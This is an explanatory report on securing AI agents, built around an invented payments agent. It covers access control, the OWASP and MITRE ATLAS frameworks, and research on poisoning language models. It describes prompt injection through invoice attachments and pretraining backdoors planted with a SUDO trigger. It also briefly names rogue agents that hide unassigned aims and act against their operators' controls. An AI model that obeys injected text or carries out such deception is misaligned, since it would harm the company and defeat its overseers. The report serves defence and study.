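# Security work for AI agents: AI system security, agent security and agent identity

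## AI agents and how computer systems control access

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal over several steps, choosing actions and carrying them out through tools. A tool is any function or service that the agent can call, such as a mailbox, a database or a payment system. A wrong answer from a chatbot without tools does no further harm unless somebody acts on it, but an agent with tools can send emails, delete records or move money itself. To do this, it needs accounts, keys and permissions, as an employee or an ordinary program would. Companies are now giving agents this access, and a branch of security work has developed in response.

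Security work for AI agents borrows most of its vocabulary from access control, the much older practice of deciding which people and programs may do what on a computer system. The borrowed terms fit agents only up to a point, because access control works best when whoever grants a program its rights knows what the program will do with them, and nobody fully knows what an agent will do.

### The agent loop

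An agent runs in a loop. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the stages. The agent takes in instructions, uses them to fetch further context from other systems, processes that context, may take an action, and returns a response. It can fetch and process context many times before it responds.

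On each turn, the program sends the model its instructions along with everything gathered so far. The model returns text that names a tool and the values to call it with, for example a search of the order database for a certain supplier. The program makes that call, appends the result and sends everything back to the model, which picks the next action. The loop stops when the model returns a final answer, or when the program reaches a limit on steps or cost that its developer set.

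So the model never accesses the database directly. Ordinary software around it holds the credentials and makes the calls. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers, accordingly defines agents as hybrids of traditional software and AI models. It divides tools into retrieval tools, which collect information, and execution tools, which change something, such as by writing a file, sending an email or running a command.

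### A payments agent

In an invented example, a company's payments agent reads supplier invoices from a mailbox, checks them against orders and prepares payments. A human accounts manager reviews the payments and releases them. The agent has six parts.

| Part | In the payments agent |
|---|---|
| Model | A language model that the company rents from an AI developer; it picks each next action |
| Instructions | The company's own text: match every invoice to an order, prepare a payment if the two agree, pass the rest to the accounts manager |
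| Memory | Notes that the agent keeps between runs, for instance that one supplier always bills freight separately |
| Mailbox | The accounts manager's mailbox for invoices, to which any outsider can write |
| Order database | What the company ordered, from whom and at what price |
| Payment system | Suppliers' bank details, draft payments and released payments |

Suppose an invoice for €4,200 arrives without an order number. The model first requests the message and its attachment. It then has the program search the order database by the supplier's name, which returns two open orders for similar amounts. To tell them apart, the model has the program search older mail and finds a delivery note that matches one of them. It then has the program create a draft payment with a one-line explanation for the accounts manager.

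A script for the same job would have stopped at the missing order number. Its programmer specified every action in advance: open the attachment, read the order number from a fixed place, compare two amounts, and create a draft or put the invoice in a queue for a person. Anyone who can read the code can list every call the script could make. The agent's search through older mail, however, was not programmed in advance. Kim and colleagues similarly distinguish traditional software, which mostly follows workflows that developers programmed beforehand, from agents, which can determine their workflow as they run, depending on the task and on what they have read.

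An agent may take different steps even when it processes the same invoice twice. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, attributes this to randomness in the model's output and to changes in the surrounding text and environment. The company is paying for that flexibility, since a script could already handle the tidy invoices.

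### Authentication, authorization and tokens

In access control, a principal is any person, organisation or program that a system can recognise and give rights to. When the accounts manager opens the payment system, the system first checks that this really is the accounts manager, which is called authentication. The password or key that the manager presents is a credential. The system then looks up what the manager may do, perhaps release payments but not add new suppliers, which is called authorization. The two can fail separately. For example, a thief with the manager's password passes authentication, but authorization still limits the thief to what the manager could do.

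Controlling access is harder when one program needs to use another on a person's behalf. A crude solution is to give the program the person's password, and *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems with this. The program has to store the password, usually in readable form. It gets far more access than it needs, and the person can't limit what it can reach or for how long. The person can revoke one program's access only by changing the password, which locks out all the others too. A break-in at any one of these programs exposes the password and everything it protects.

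OAuth, the standard that Hardt edited, lets a person allow one program to use another service for them without sharing a password. Hardt's own example is a woman who wants a printing service to print photos that she keeps on a photo-sharing site. There are four roles. She is the user (the standard's wider term is "resource owner"). The printing service is the client. The photo site, which holds the photos, is the resource server. The authorization server is a login service that the photo site trusts, and the same company may well run both. In the most familiar version the consent runs as follows:

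1. The printing service sends her browser to the authorization server, together with its own identifier and the scope it wants. A scope is the set of actions that it is asking to perform, here reading certain photos.
2. She logs in at the authorization server and agrees or refuses. Her password never reaches the printing service.
3. If she agrees, the authorization server sends her browser back to the printing service with a short code. The code works once, and Hardt recommends a lifetime of ten minutes at most.
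4. The printing service proves its own identity to the authorization server and swaps the code for an access token, a piece of data that lets its holder use a service within stated limits.
5. The printing service presents the token to the photo site, which checks it and hands over the photos.

The access token usually expires soon; in Hardt's sample response, it lasts one hour. The authorization server can also issue a refresh token, which the client can use to get new access tokens of the same or narrower scope without the user being present.

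The payments agent gets access to the mailbox in the same way. The accounts manager is the user, the agent is the client, the mail provider's login service is the authorization server, and its mail service is the resource server. Agents usually get access this way. Booth and colleagues describe OAuth as the primary method for authorizing agents' access under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI agents to tools and data.

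OAuth suits agents less well than it appears to. The authorization server defines the scopes, and a client can only request those. If the mail provider's only scope for reading is "read all mail", the agent gets access to all the manager's mail, including messages it doesn't need. The manager also consents only once, at the start, and refresh tokens can extend that consent over months of work. This is no great worry with a printing service, because a person who agrees to have photos printed has a fair idea of what the service will do with them.

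### Service accounts and least privilege

A program such as a nightly backup runs without a user to approve its access, so it logs in through a service account, which belongs to software rather than a person. An administrator creates the account, sets its rights and gives the program a credential. OAuth has a close equivalent, which Hardt calls the client credentials grant. The program authenticates as itself and receives a token for resources it controls, or for access that someone has arranged with the authorization server beforehand.

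The payments agent uses both routes. It reads the mailbox through the manager's consent, a simple case of delegation, and uses service accounts to reach the order database and the payment system. A token issued through the manager's consent should give the agent no more access than the manager has. With a service account, the administrator sets the limit, which may exceed the access of any single employee.

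Sharing accounts makes this worse. If a company lets its payments agent log in with an account that the finance department's other programs already use, the agent gets every right that any of those programs ever needed. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports on a January 2026 survey of 228 IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, in which 43% said their agents use shared or generic service accounts. Aembit, which sells access management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions, so it had an interest in finding a problem. But a shared account gives an agent these extra rights however common the practice is.

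The standard remedy is least privilege, the rule that a principal gets only the rights its task needs, and only for as long as it needs them. Under this rule, the payments agent could read one mailbox, read orders and create draft payments, but it could not release payments, change suppliers' bank details or delete mail. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors say strict adherence to the rule is critical for agents because an agent's privileges directly determine how much risk it can introduce.

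### Granting rights before the behaviour is known

Applying least privilege to a script is mostly routine. An engineer reads the code, lists the calls it makes and grants only those. An agent's calls can't be listed this way. Booth and colleagues treat this as an open question and ask industry how to establish least privilege for an agent when its required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed".

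Access control still limits what the agent can do here. If the agent's service account has no right to release payments, the payment system will refuse to release one, whatever text the model produces. The difficulty is deciding which rights to grant. If the administrator had granted only the calls needed for a straightforward invoice, the agent could not have searched older mail, and the €4,200 invoice would have gone to a person. Granting every right that might be useful later would let the model misuse any of them by mistake. It would also make them available to anyone who manages a prompt injection, which means placing text where a model will read it so that the model follows it as an instruction.

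Some tools give an agent few choices. Stein (2026) points out in *How are AI agents used?* that a tool that only transfers cryptocurrency has a clear risk profile, whereas a browser tool can download malware as well as the file a task needs. Permission to use a browser therefore barely limits what an agent can do with it.

Companies also give broad rights to employees, who are unpredictable too, but they have other ways to keep employees in check. An employee can be fired or prosecuted, works at a pace that colleagues can follow, and may well stop to ask about an odd request. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors warn that governance designed for people does not always carry over to agents, and that agents can act faster than people can monitor them. An agent on a service account therefore has the same standing access as a script, but its behaviour is not fixed, and few of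 the constraints that keep an employee careful apply to it.

Many systems check a program's rights once, when it starts, and the same agencies point out that an attacker can then exploit that approval long after circumstances have changed. Administrators also tend to put off narrowing an agent's permissions. In *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, Zorz (2026) quotes Raghu Nandakumara, an executive at the security company Illumio, as saying that organisations plan to lock an agent down once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes".

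### How much access agents have in 2026

The broadest measurement comes from Stein, who works at the UK AI Security Institute and tracked 177,436 publicly available MCP tools from November 2024 to February 2026. Over that period, tools that change something, rather than read or analyse, rose from 27% to 65% of downloads. The number of MCP servers (the small programs that offer such tools to agents) able to make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Downloads measure use only roughly because they count installations, not calls, and Stein cautions that they may mostly reflect what developers are trying out. The count also excludes companies' private tools. Still, building an agent that can make payments is no longer unusual, which is hard to reconcile with the advice of the Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive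 tasks.

Surveys address live use more directly, but they disagree. Postman, which makes software for building APIs (the interfaces through which programs call one another), surveyed nearly 9,000 developers, architects and executives. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running* that a quarter of the organisations have agents calling their APIs in production, meaning on the live systems that run the business. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey, only 15% said that they do not use agents in production, which would suggest a share several times higher. The gap is partly due to the questions, because Postman asked about an organisation's APIs and the Alliance asked about production environments of any kind. But the 15% also looks too low, because Baron reports that 18% of the Alliance's respondents use no AI agents at all. Postman's figure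 comes from a far larger sample and is the safer starting point.

In the survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers that Zorz describes, 70% said that AI at their organisations now decides and acts alone in cases where, a year earlier, a person would have had to approve. Roughly three in ten would let an agent change a production environment without anyone checking its work.

The trend may not be consistent. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports on two surveys by the technology publication VentureBeat. In July 2026, 75% of respondents whose organisations deploy autonomous agents said that they allow certain production changes on automated checks alone, or are working to allow them within a year. In August, the figure was 56%. The 19-point fall may partly reflect differences in who responded, and the question does not separate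 organisations that already allow such changes from those that only plan to.

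## Three kinds of security work and what each protects

The payments agent could fail because somebody altered its model, because it misused permissions it legitimately held, or because nobody can tell which program acted and for whom. Different specialists work on each problem.

AI system security protects the model, its training data and the software that runs it. It defends against people who want to steal the model, alter it or corrupt the data. The work produces verified model files, inventories of components and reports on the attacks testers have tried. Engineers who know machine learning usually do this work, often at the company that develops the model.

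Agent security protects what the agent can reach, which here means the accounts manager's mail, the suppliers' bank details and the company's money. It defends against outsiders who write text that the agent will read, against users who ask for more than they should get, and against the agent's own mistakes. It produces permission limits, approval steps, isolated environments for running the agent, and alarms for unusual behaviour. The work usually falls to application security engineers and the team that built the agent.

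Agent identity architecture protects the link between an action and whoever authorised it. It defends against impostors, stolen credentials, and ordinary confusion that leaves an action with no traceable author. Identity and access management teams, who already issue employees' accounts, design a separate identity for each agent, short-lived credentials, a register of agents and their owners, and records of delegation.

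In practice the three kinds of work overlap. OWASP, a non-profit community best known for its lists of common flaws in web software, also runs the GenAI Security Project for generative AI. The project's guide, *Securing Agentic Applications V2* (2026), covers identity and access controls, runtime protection and supply chain security together.

### Defensive AI and AI safety research

Using AI to defend networks is different from the three kinds of work above, which protect AI itself. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes defenders who use AI to analyse network traffic and find flaws in source code. If a defender's tool is itself an agent, it needs securing too. An agent that can disconnect suspicious machines needs limits as much as the payments agent does.

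Attackers use AI as well, and they can attack a company that has no agents. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has responded to many intrusions in which attackers used agents to automate parts of the work. According to CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), these tools increase the speed and scale of attacks but do not change the techniques. The agency therefore recommends familiar defenses, such as patching software promptly and strengthening login checks.

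AI safety research asks how to build models that behave as people intend. It borders on agent security when an agent misbehaves without any attacker. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) calls this an "SI control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker directed and that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. SI stands for "super intelligence", the term these US agencies now use for AI. A safety researcher would want to know why the model did this and how to train it differently, while a security engineer has to contain the agent whether or not anyone finds out why.

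### Four faults in the payments agent

Suppose somebody replaces the model file with an altered copy that works normally, except that it approves any invoice containing a certain phrase. Kim and colleagues class this as model poisoning by an internal adversary. They rate it the most severe threat in their survey but a less practical one, because the attacker first needs access to the agent's components. This is a problem for AI system security. An engineer can compute the file's cryptographic fingerprint before loading it and compare it with the one the developer published. This catches a swapped file, but not a backdoor that was already in the file when the developer computed the fingerprint. Since the company in the example rents its model and never sees the file, the AI developer has to run the check, and the company can only ask for evidence that the developer did so.

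Agent security covers a malicious invoice attachment with hidden instructions for the agent to send the payment to a new account. AI developers train models to ignore such instructions, so the problem also falls partly under AI system security. But the developer doesn't know what this particular agent can access, and the company can't retrain a rented model, so whoever grants the agent its rights has to take responsibility for the fault. Kim and colleagues also describe a version without hidden instructions, in which the attacker supplies a false value for a sensitive financial field. A model that resisted every injected instruction could still copy the fraudster's account number into a draft. The better defence in this case is to check the number against the bank details on file, which is an old accounting control.

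Suppose ten agents share one key to the payment system, and a draft payment to an unknown account appears. The log shows the key but not which agent used it, and revoking the key stops all ten. This is a problem for agent identity architecture. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors recommend building each agent as a distinct principal with its own keys or certificates. It is also a problem for agent security, because a shared key gives each agent the combined rights of all ten. If the identity team issues ten new keys and leaves those combined rights on each, the log will show which agent's key was used, but a thief with one key can do as much damage as before.

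The hardest fault to classify is a payment that matches the order but that the company didn't want to make. Suppose the company later lets the agent release payments under €5,000 without review, and the agent pays the €4,200 invoice. The supplier is genuine and the amount is right, but half the goods arrived damaged, and the accounts manager had agreed by phone to withhold payment. The model file is intact, nobody planted any text, and the log correctly shows who paid.

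This probably doesn't count as a control incident under the US agencies' definition. The definition includes implicit policies, and "don't pay for damaged goods" might be one, but the agent stayed within its limits and had no way to learn of the phone call. The fault lies in the decision to drop the review, so the finance department should take responsibility. Agent security can help by adding a delay during which the manager can cancel a payment. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors tell organisations to define legal accountability and risk ownership in their policies, which would at least settle who is responsible before the money is paid.

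Industry guides don't agree on who should do the work. Cycode, which sells application security, aims its *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* guide at application security, platform, AI engineering and development operations teams. The industry site NHIMG assigns tool use, delegated access and monitoring to identity, privileged access and AI governance teams. Each guide is written for its own readers, and neither measures who does the work in companies today.

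### OWASP's list of agent risks

The OWASP GenAI Security Project published the *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026* on 9 December 2025, and the list was still current in early December 2026. According to the project, more than 100 experts, researchers and practitioners contributed. The table below applies each risk to the payments agent and assigns it to the kind of work that fits best. The assignments are not OWASP's.

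| OWASP risk | In the payments agent | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent goal hijack | Text in an invoice turns the agent from matching orders to paying a fraudster | Agent security |
| ASI02 Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses its ordinary mail search to collect confidential messages | Agent security |
| ASI03 Identity and privilege abuse | A leaked key opens records that no invoice requires | Agent identity |
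| ASI04 Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | An outside tool for reading invoices comes with hidden instructions | AI system security |
| ASI05 Unexpected code execution | The agent runs program code from an attachment | Agent security |
| ASI06 Memory and context poisoning | A false note about a supplier's new bank account misleads later runs | Agent security |
| ASI07 Insecure inter-agent communication | A forged message from the "purchasing agent" confirms a fake order | Agent identity |
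| ASI08 Cascading failures | Budgeting and ordering agents act on a price that the payments agent misread | Agent security |
| ASI09 Human-agent trust exploitation | A confident explanation persuades the accounts manager to release a bad payment | Agent security |
| ASI10 Rogue agents | The agent pursues an aim that nobody gave it, and hides this | Agent security |

Some of these could fit in another category. Kim and colleagues group memory poisoning with model poisoning as an attack from inside the agent, which would make it AI system security. This report puts it under agent security because an outsider could also plant the false note through an invoice. Containing rogue agents is security work, but studying what causes them to go rogue belongs to safety research.

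*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), which announces the list, gives a named incident for six of the ten risks, but for neither of the two identity risks. This doesn't mean that identity failures are rare, because Cycode's guide maps real incidents to all ten risks. However, OWASP's announcement gives less evidence of them than of hijacked goals or misused tools.

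Only one of the ten risks belongs to AI system security, because OWASP covers most risks of that kind in a companion list for applications built on language models. SC Media reports that that list's 2026 edition includes data and model poisoning, disclosure of sensitive information and weaknesses in the data stores that models search. Prompt injection ranks first, and excessive agency, which means that a system has more power to act than it should, ranks third. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) says that contributors drew on thousands of real incidents for this edition, so the ranking has a firmer basis than expert opinion alone.

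### MITRE ATLAS

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, has long maintained ATT&CK, a catalogue of the methods attackers use against ordinary computer systems. ATLAS is its counterpart for AI. It sorts attacks into tactics, which are an attacker's goals at a given stage, and techniques, which are the ways to achieve them. The July 2026 release of *ATLAS* (2026) has 16 tactics. MITRE tags techniques by the systems they concern, including agentic AI, and grades the evidence for each. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), the grade "feasible" means that a technique has worked in a research or academic setting.

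The malicious invoice attack uses several tactics. A fraudster finds out that the company handles invoices with an agent (reconnaissance), sets up a convincing supplier address (resource development) and gets the invoice into the mailbox (initial access). The agent then gathers old messages for the fraudster (collection) and sends them out (exfiltration), or alters a payment (impact). At each stage, a defender can ask which control would have stopped the attack. MITRE (2026) analyzed attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in much the same way and looked for chokepoints, the techniques that attackers depend on.

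OWASP's list is organized by what goes wrong, and ATLAS by what an attacker does. ATLAS therefore has no natural place for the unwanted payment, and the nearest entry on OWASP's list, rogue agents, doesn't fit it either. The two frameworks are also less independent than they look, because Zenity, a company that sells agent security, worked with MITRE on the agent techniques added to ATLAS in autumn 2025, and its chief technology officer sat on the review board for OWASP's agentic list.

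*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a draft NIST taxonomy of attacks and defences, sets out common terms for other standards to build on. It concentrates on attacks against agents. NIST is taking comments on the draft until 18 December (NIST, 2026).

### The Five Eyes guidance

The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* on 1 May 2026. The six agencies, which include both CISA and the National Security Agency from the US, belong to the Five Eyes, the five countries' intelligence partnership. They divide the risks of agents into five categories:

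- Privilege risks: an agent has more access than it needs, or somebody steals its credentials or impersonates it.
- Design and configuration risks: the setup is insecure, for instance because an outside component comes with more rights than it needs.
- Behaviour risks: an agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended, deceives people, or follows an attacker.
- Structural risks: a fault in one component spreads through connected agents and tools.
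- Accountability risks: nobody can work out which decision caused an outcome.

One of the agencies' scenarios could easily happen to the payments agent. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews its permissions only at deployment. Other agents come to trust its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, gains the agent's rights, and uses them to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action. Preventing this would take all three kinds of work, because somebody has to vet the tool, limit the agent's rights and record whom it acts for.

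The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Read strictly, this rules out even a payments agent that only drafts, because it handles suppliers' bank details and the accounts manager's mail. Where organisations do use agents, the agencies want them to expand the agents' access in stages. They also suggest considering whether a repetitive task could be reduced or dropped instead of given to an agent.

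### Whether this is a new discipline

The same guidance takes a side in a dispute about the field itself. The agencies want organisations to handle AI security within established cyber security frameworks and not as a standalone discipline. Their argument runs:

1. AI systems are IT systems. They run on software and hardware, communicate over networks and face many of the same threats.
2. Proven principles, such as layered defences, identity management, continuous monitoring and incident response, therefore apply to them.
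3. As organisations build AI into their operations, the distinction between AI risks and other security risks disappears, so a single framework keeps governance consistent.

The first premise is hard to deny, and MITRE's catalogues support it. Of the 16 tactics in ATLAS, 14 link to a counterpart in ATT&CK. The other two cover gaining access to a model and preparing an attack on it. But tactics are broad, and one such as stealing data covers many different attacks, so the overlap shows that attackers' aims have carried over, but not that defences have. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) also records new AI-focused techniques in ATT&CK's October release. These include prompt injection and data theft through AI agents, according to the Japanese news report *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* (三村, 2026).

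Opponents mostly dispute the second premise. Kim and colleagues argue that agents create security challenges "fundamentally different from those in traditional software systems", and Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that once AI began taking actions, "the nature of security changed forever". The case for this view has three parts.

One is the unpredictable behaviour that makes least privilege hard to apply to agents. NIST (2026) has published a related mathematical proof that extends Kurt Gödel's logic to AI. Gödel's incompleteness theorems showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. NIST presents the proof as support for securing AI by continuous monitoring and updating. This gives the opponents limited help, because the agencies already list continuous monitoring as an established principle.

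A stronger argument is that language models mix instructions with data. Databases once had a similar weakness, in which text typed into a web form could run as a command. Programmers fixed it by sending the command and the user's text separately. A language model receives the company's instructions and the supplier's invoice as one stream of text, and there is no equally dependable way to separate them. The agencies' side can answer that security engineers often have to use components they can't fix, so they restrict what those components can reach. In the OWASP GenAI Security Project's September announcement, Steve Wilson, who founded OWASP's list for language models, similarly recommends assuming that AI will sometimes be fooled and enforcing limits on what it can access and do. But such limits sacrifice more usefulness here than usual, since an agent that never read outsiders' text could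 not process invoices.

The remaining part is delegation chains, in which one agent passes work to another. If the payments agent asks a second agent to check a delivery and that agent starts a third, the third may present a valid credential even though no person decided that it should act. Access control has long dealt with programs that act for people, for example through OAuth, so this looks more like an extension of existing work than a break with it. But the agencies admit that operators can't always see such chains.

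The opponents' best reply is that the agencies concede, in the same document, that tools for securing agents have gaps, that the relevant standards are immature and that analysing components one at a time is insufficient. They recommend borrowing a method from safety engineering that studies how accidents arise from interactions between parts. So the old principles apply to agents but are not enough to secure them.

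The agencies' best reply is that a field can need new methods and still be part of cyber security. Web security developed its own specialists, tools and risk lists, many of them from OWASP, and remained within cyber security. New institutions for agent security are forming there too. In June, Poireault (2026) reported in *Infosecurity Europe* that OWASP was setting up a research council for agent security. The four faults are another reason to keep the work together. An AI security team cut off from the identity team could spend months hardening the payments agent against malicious invoices while ten agents went on sharing a key.

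The agencies therefore have the better argument about how to organise the work. Even so, a company's current security staff may not be able to do it. An engineer who has spent a career on access control will know what to do about the shared key, but may never have tested whether a model follows instructions hidden in an invoice.

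## Securing models, data and the software that runs them

A company that rents its model, like the one with the payments agent, never sees most of the work of AI system security. The AI developer collects the training data, trains the model and guards the weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. A serving system loads the weights and answers requests. The company's own application sends those requests and acts on the answers. A fault at an early stage can pass unnoticed into every later stage.

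| Stage | Asset | Attack | Control | Specialist's task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Text and examples the model learns from | Planting poisoned documents | Source records, filtering, tests for backdoors | Trace each data set to its origin and decide what to exclude |
| Weights | The model files | Copying them, altering them, hiding code in them | Access limits, safe file formats, signatures | Cut the list of people and programs that can read or replace the files |
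| Serving system | Machines and libraries that run the model | Slipping malicious code into a library | Fixed versions, an inventory of components | Find every machine that runs a compromised version |
| Application | Prompts, keys and the model's replies | Reading or rewriting traffic at a gateway | Direct connections, checks on tool calls | Map every intermediary between the application and the model |

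### Poisoned training data

Developers first train a language model on an enormous body of text, much of it from the public web, in a stage called pretraining. In post-training, they use smaller sets of chosen examples to teach the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Because anyone can publish a web page, an attacker can try to plant a backdoor during pretraining. A backdoor is behaviour that stays hidden until a certain phrase, called the trigger, appears in the input.

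*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests the assumption in earlier research that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which for a large model means an impractical amount of text. For this joint study, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights). In the main runs, each model was trained on about 20 tokens (fragments of text, unrelated to access tokens) per parameter, so the largest was trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest.

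The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. According to Anthropic, each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and 400 to 900 random tokens. A model that learned the association would write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

To measure this, the team compared the perplexity of the models' output with and without the trigger. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. A perplexity of 50 means that each token is, on average, as hard to predict as a draw from 50 equally likely tokens. An increase of 50 already meant visibly degraded text. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, while with 100 documents the attack failed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's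 training data and 0.00016% of the largest's. The attack's success therefore depended on the number of documents and hardly at all on their share of the training data.

The backdoor only made models write nonsense. In the payments agent, it would stall the invoice queue, which somebody would notice, but it would not send money to a fraudster. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive realistic post-training, or whether 250 documents could teach a model to take a harmful action in a particular situation. Their largest model had 13 billion parameters. In a separate experiment, a backdoor that switched a model's language from English to German slowly weakened as the model trained on more clean text.

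*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested whether backdoors survive when poisoned models go through a full, clean post-training pipeline to become agents that write command-line instructions. With the more effective of two poison designs, the backdoor survived in models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. On ordinary command-line requests, the poisoned models produced the attacker's output in 0.0% of samples, so routine testing would have missed the backdoor. However, the poison made up 0.1% of the data, hundreds of times the share in the training data of Souly and colleagues' largest model. An attacker could perhaps still supply that much text, since Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that about 0.27% of one widely used training set could be poisoned through Wikipedia alone.

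Later training on clean data removes some backdoors, but developers can't rely on it. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 90 of 4,500 refusal examples (2%) made the attack work on over 90% of prompts with the trigger. A later round of clean training on preferred and rejected answers deactivated a backdoor planted this way. The agents in the October study went through the same type of training and kept their backdoors. Planting a backdoor in pretraining may make it more durable, but the two experiments also used different models and payloads.

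The remaining controls are to filter data before training and to search the finished model for backdoors. Filtering is hard because the largest model's training data is equivalent to about 155 million documents of the same average length as the poisoned ones. Anthropic still considers poisoning somewhat easier to defend against than to carry out, since the attacker has to plant the documents first and the defender can then inspect both the data and the model. It also argues that the attacker's main difficulty is getting into the training set, because an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer. If so, a developer gains more from controlling which sources it accepts than from looking for individual bad documents.

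The payments company could also create this problem itself by fine-tuning a model, which means training it further, on several years of invoices and the agent's past actions. Outsiders wrote many of those invoices. Souly and colleagues found that in fine-tuning, too, an attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. *Malice in Agentland* describes how attackers can plant backdoors in agents through the records of web browsing and tool use that developers fine-tune them on. The company's specialist would therefore need to know who could write to the mailbox during the years the training set covers.

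### Stolen weights and unsafe files

Weights are easy to copy. At two bytes per parameter, a 13-billion-parameter model takes up 26 gigabytes and fits on a memory stick. The leading models are far larger. A thief can run the copy without the developer's monitoring, train away its refusals, and test attacks on it as often as they like. A fraudster could use a stolen general-purpose model to find out which invoices fool it, even though it would not contain the payments company's bank details.

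The developer's first defence is to let very few people and programs read the model's weight files, and to encrypt them wherever they are stored. It can also limit how much data leaves the serving machines. These machines normally send out text, a few kilobytes at a time, so a low limit slows a thief without affecting customers. These measures don't protect open-weight models, whose developers publish the files for anyone to download.

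The main worry with published models is tampering. An attacker can take a published model, fine-tune a backdoor into it and upload the result to a public hub such as Hugging Face under a plausible name. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists such copies among the supply chain attacks on agents.

Opening a model file can also compromise the computer. Many developers have saved models in Python's pickle format, which stores instructions for rebuilding an object as well as its contents. Loading the file runs those instructions, and an attacker can add others, for example to copy every key on the machine. Safer formats such as safetensors hold only the model's numbers and a description of their layout, but those numbers can still contain a backdoor. Data sets can carry the same risk as pickle files when they come with a program to load them.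 *Lifting the Veil on Composition, Risks, and Mitigations* (2024) cites the discovery of nine malicious loading scripts on Hugging Face. An engineer who has to open an unfamiliar file should use an isolated machine that holds no credentials.

### Model signing and provenance

Comparing a file's fingerprint with the published one catches a swapped file only if the attacker couldn't also change the published fingerprint. If both sit on the same compromised website, they will match. A digital signature closes this gap:

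1. The developer computes a fingerprint for each file in the release, including the weights and settings, and lists them in a manifest.
2. It signs the manifest with a private key that it keeps off the website.
3. The customer checks the signature with the developer's public key, which has to come through a channel that the attacker doesn't control.
4. The customer recomputes the fingerprints and compares them with the manifest. Changing a single number in the weights produces a mismatch.

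The developer also signs a provenance statement, which records the base model, data and training code that produced the weights. If a data set later turns out to be poisoned, an engineer can use these statements to find every model trained on it. But a signed statement can be false or incomplete, and anyone who steals the private key can sign anything in the developer's name.

A valid signature shows that the files have not changed since the key holder signed them. Like a fingerprint, it gives no evidence about how the model behaves. If Anthropic had signed one of the study's poisoned models, every check would have passed. Only backdoor tests can look for hidden behaviour, and they can miss a trigger that the tester never tries. Signing is still worthwhile because it narrows down the source of a fault. If a signed model misbehaves, the fault probably arose before release or outside the model.

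### Compromised libraries

The software that serves a model and the application that calls it depend on dozens of outside packages. Attackers can exploit this by registering a name one typo away from a popular package's, taking over a maintainer's account, or hiding malicious code in a proposed improvement. *Lifting the Veil on Composition, Risks, and Mitigations* lists all of these attacks, which are familiar from ordinary software. In an AI system, however, the compromised library may run where the weights are stored or handle every prompt.

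LiteLLM, an open-source program that connects applications to many different models, suffered such a compromise in March 2026. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026) traces it to a stolen publishing token, the credential LiteLLM's maintainers use to release new versions. The thieves obtained the token through an earlier compromise of Trivy, a tool that scans software for security flaws. An academic paper that Crosley discusses instead calls the incident dependency confusion, in which an installer fetches an attacker's public package in place of a private one with the same name. Restricting where packages come from stops dependency confusion, but not a malicious release from the genuine account. To guard against that, a company needs to lock its software to exact versions and wait before accepting new ones.

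However, fixed versions delay security patches. Engineers usually compromise by keeping an inventory of every component, so that they can quickly update the affected machines when a warning arrives. An inventory is less useful for skills, the add-on instructions and code that some agents install from shared registries. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, one malicious entry can spread to every agent that installs skills automatically, and checking a skill's fingerprint does not reveal how the skill affects the agent's behaviour.

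### Gateways between application and model

Many applications reach their models through a router, also called a gateway, which accepts requests in one format and forwards them to a model provider. A company can then use one API key for many models, switch models when one fails, and often pay less. The encryption that protects web traffic ends at the router, which opens a second encrypted connection to the provider. The router can therefore read and change everything that passes through it. For the payments agent, that includes the invoices, the model's replies and the account number in each draft payment.

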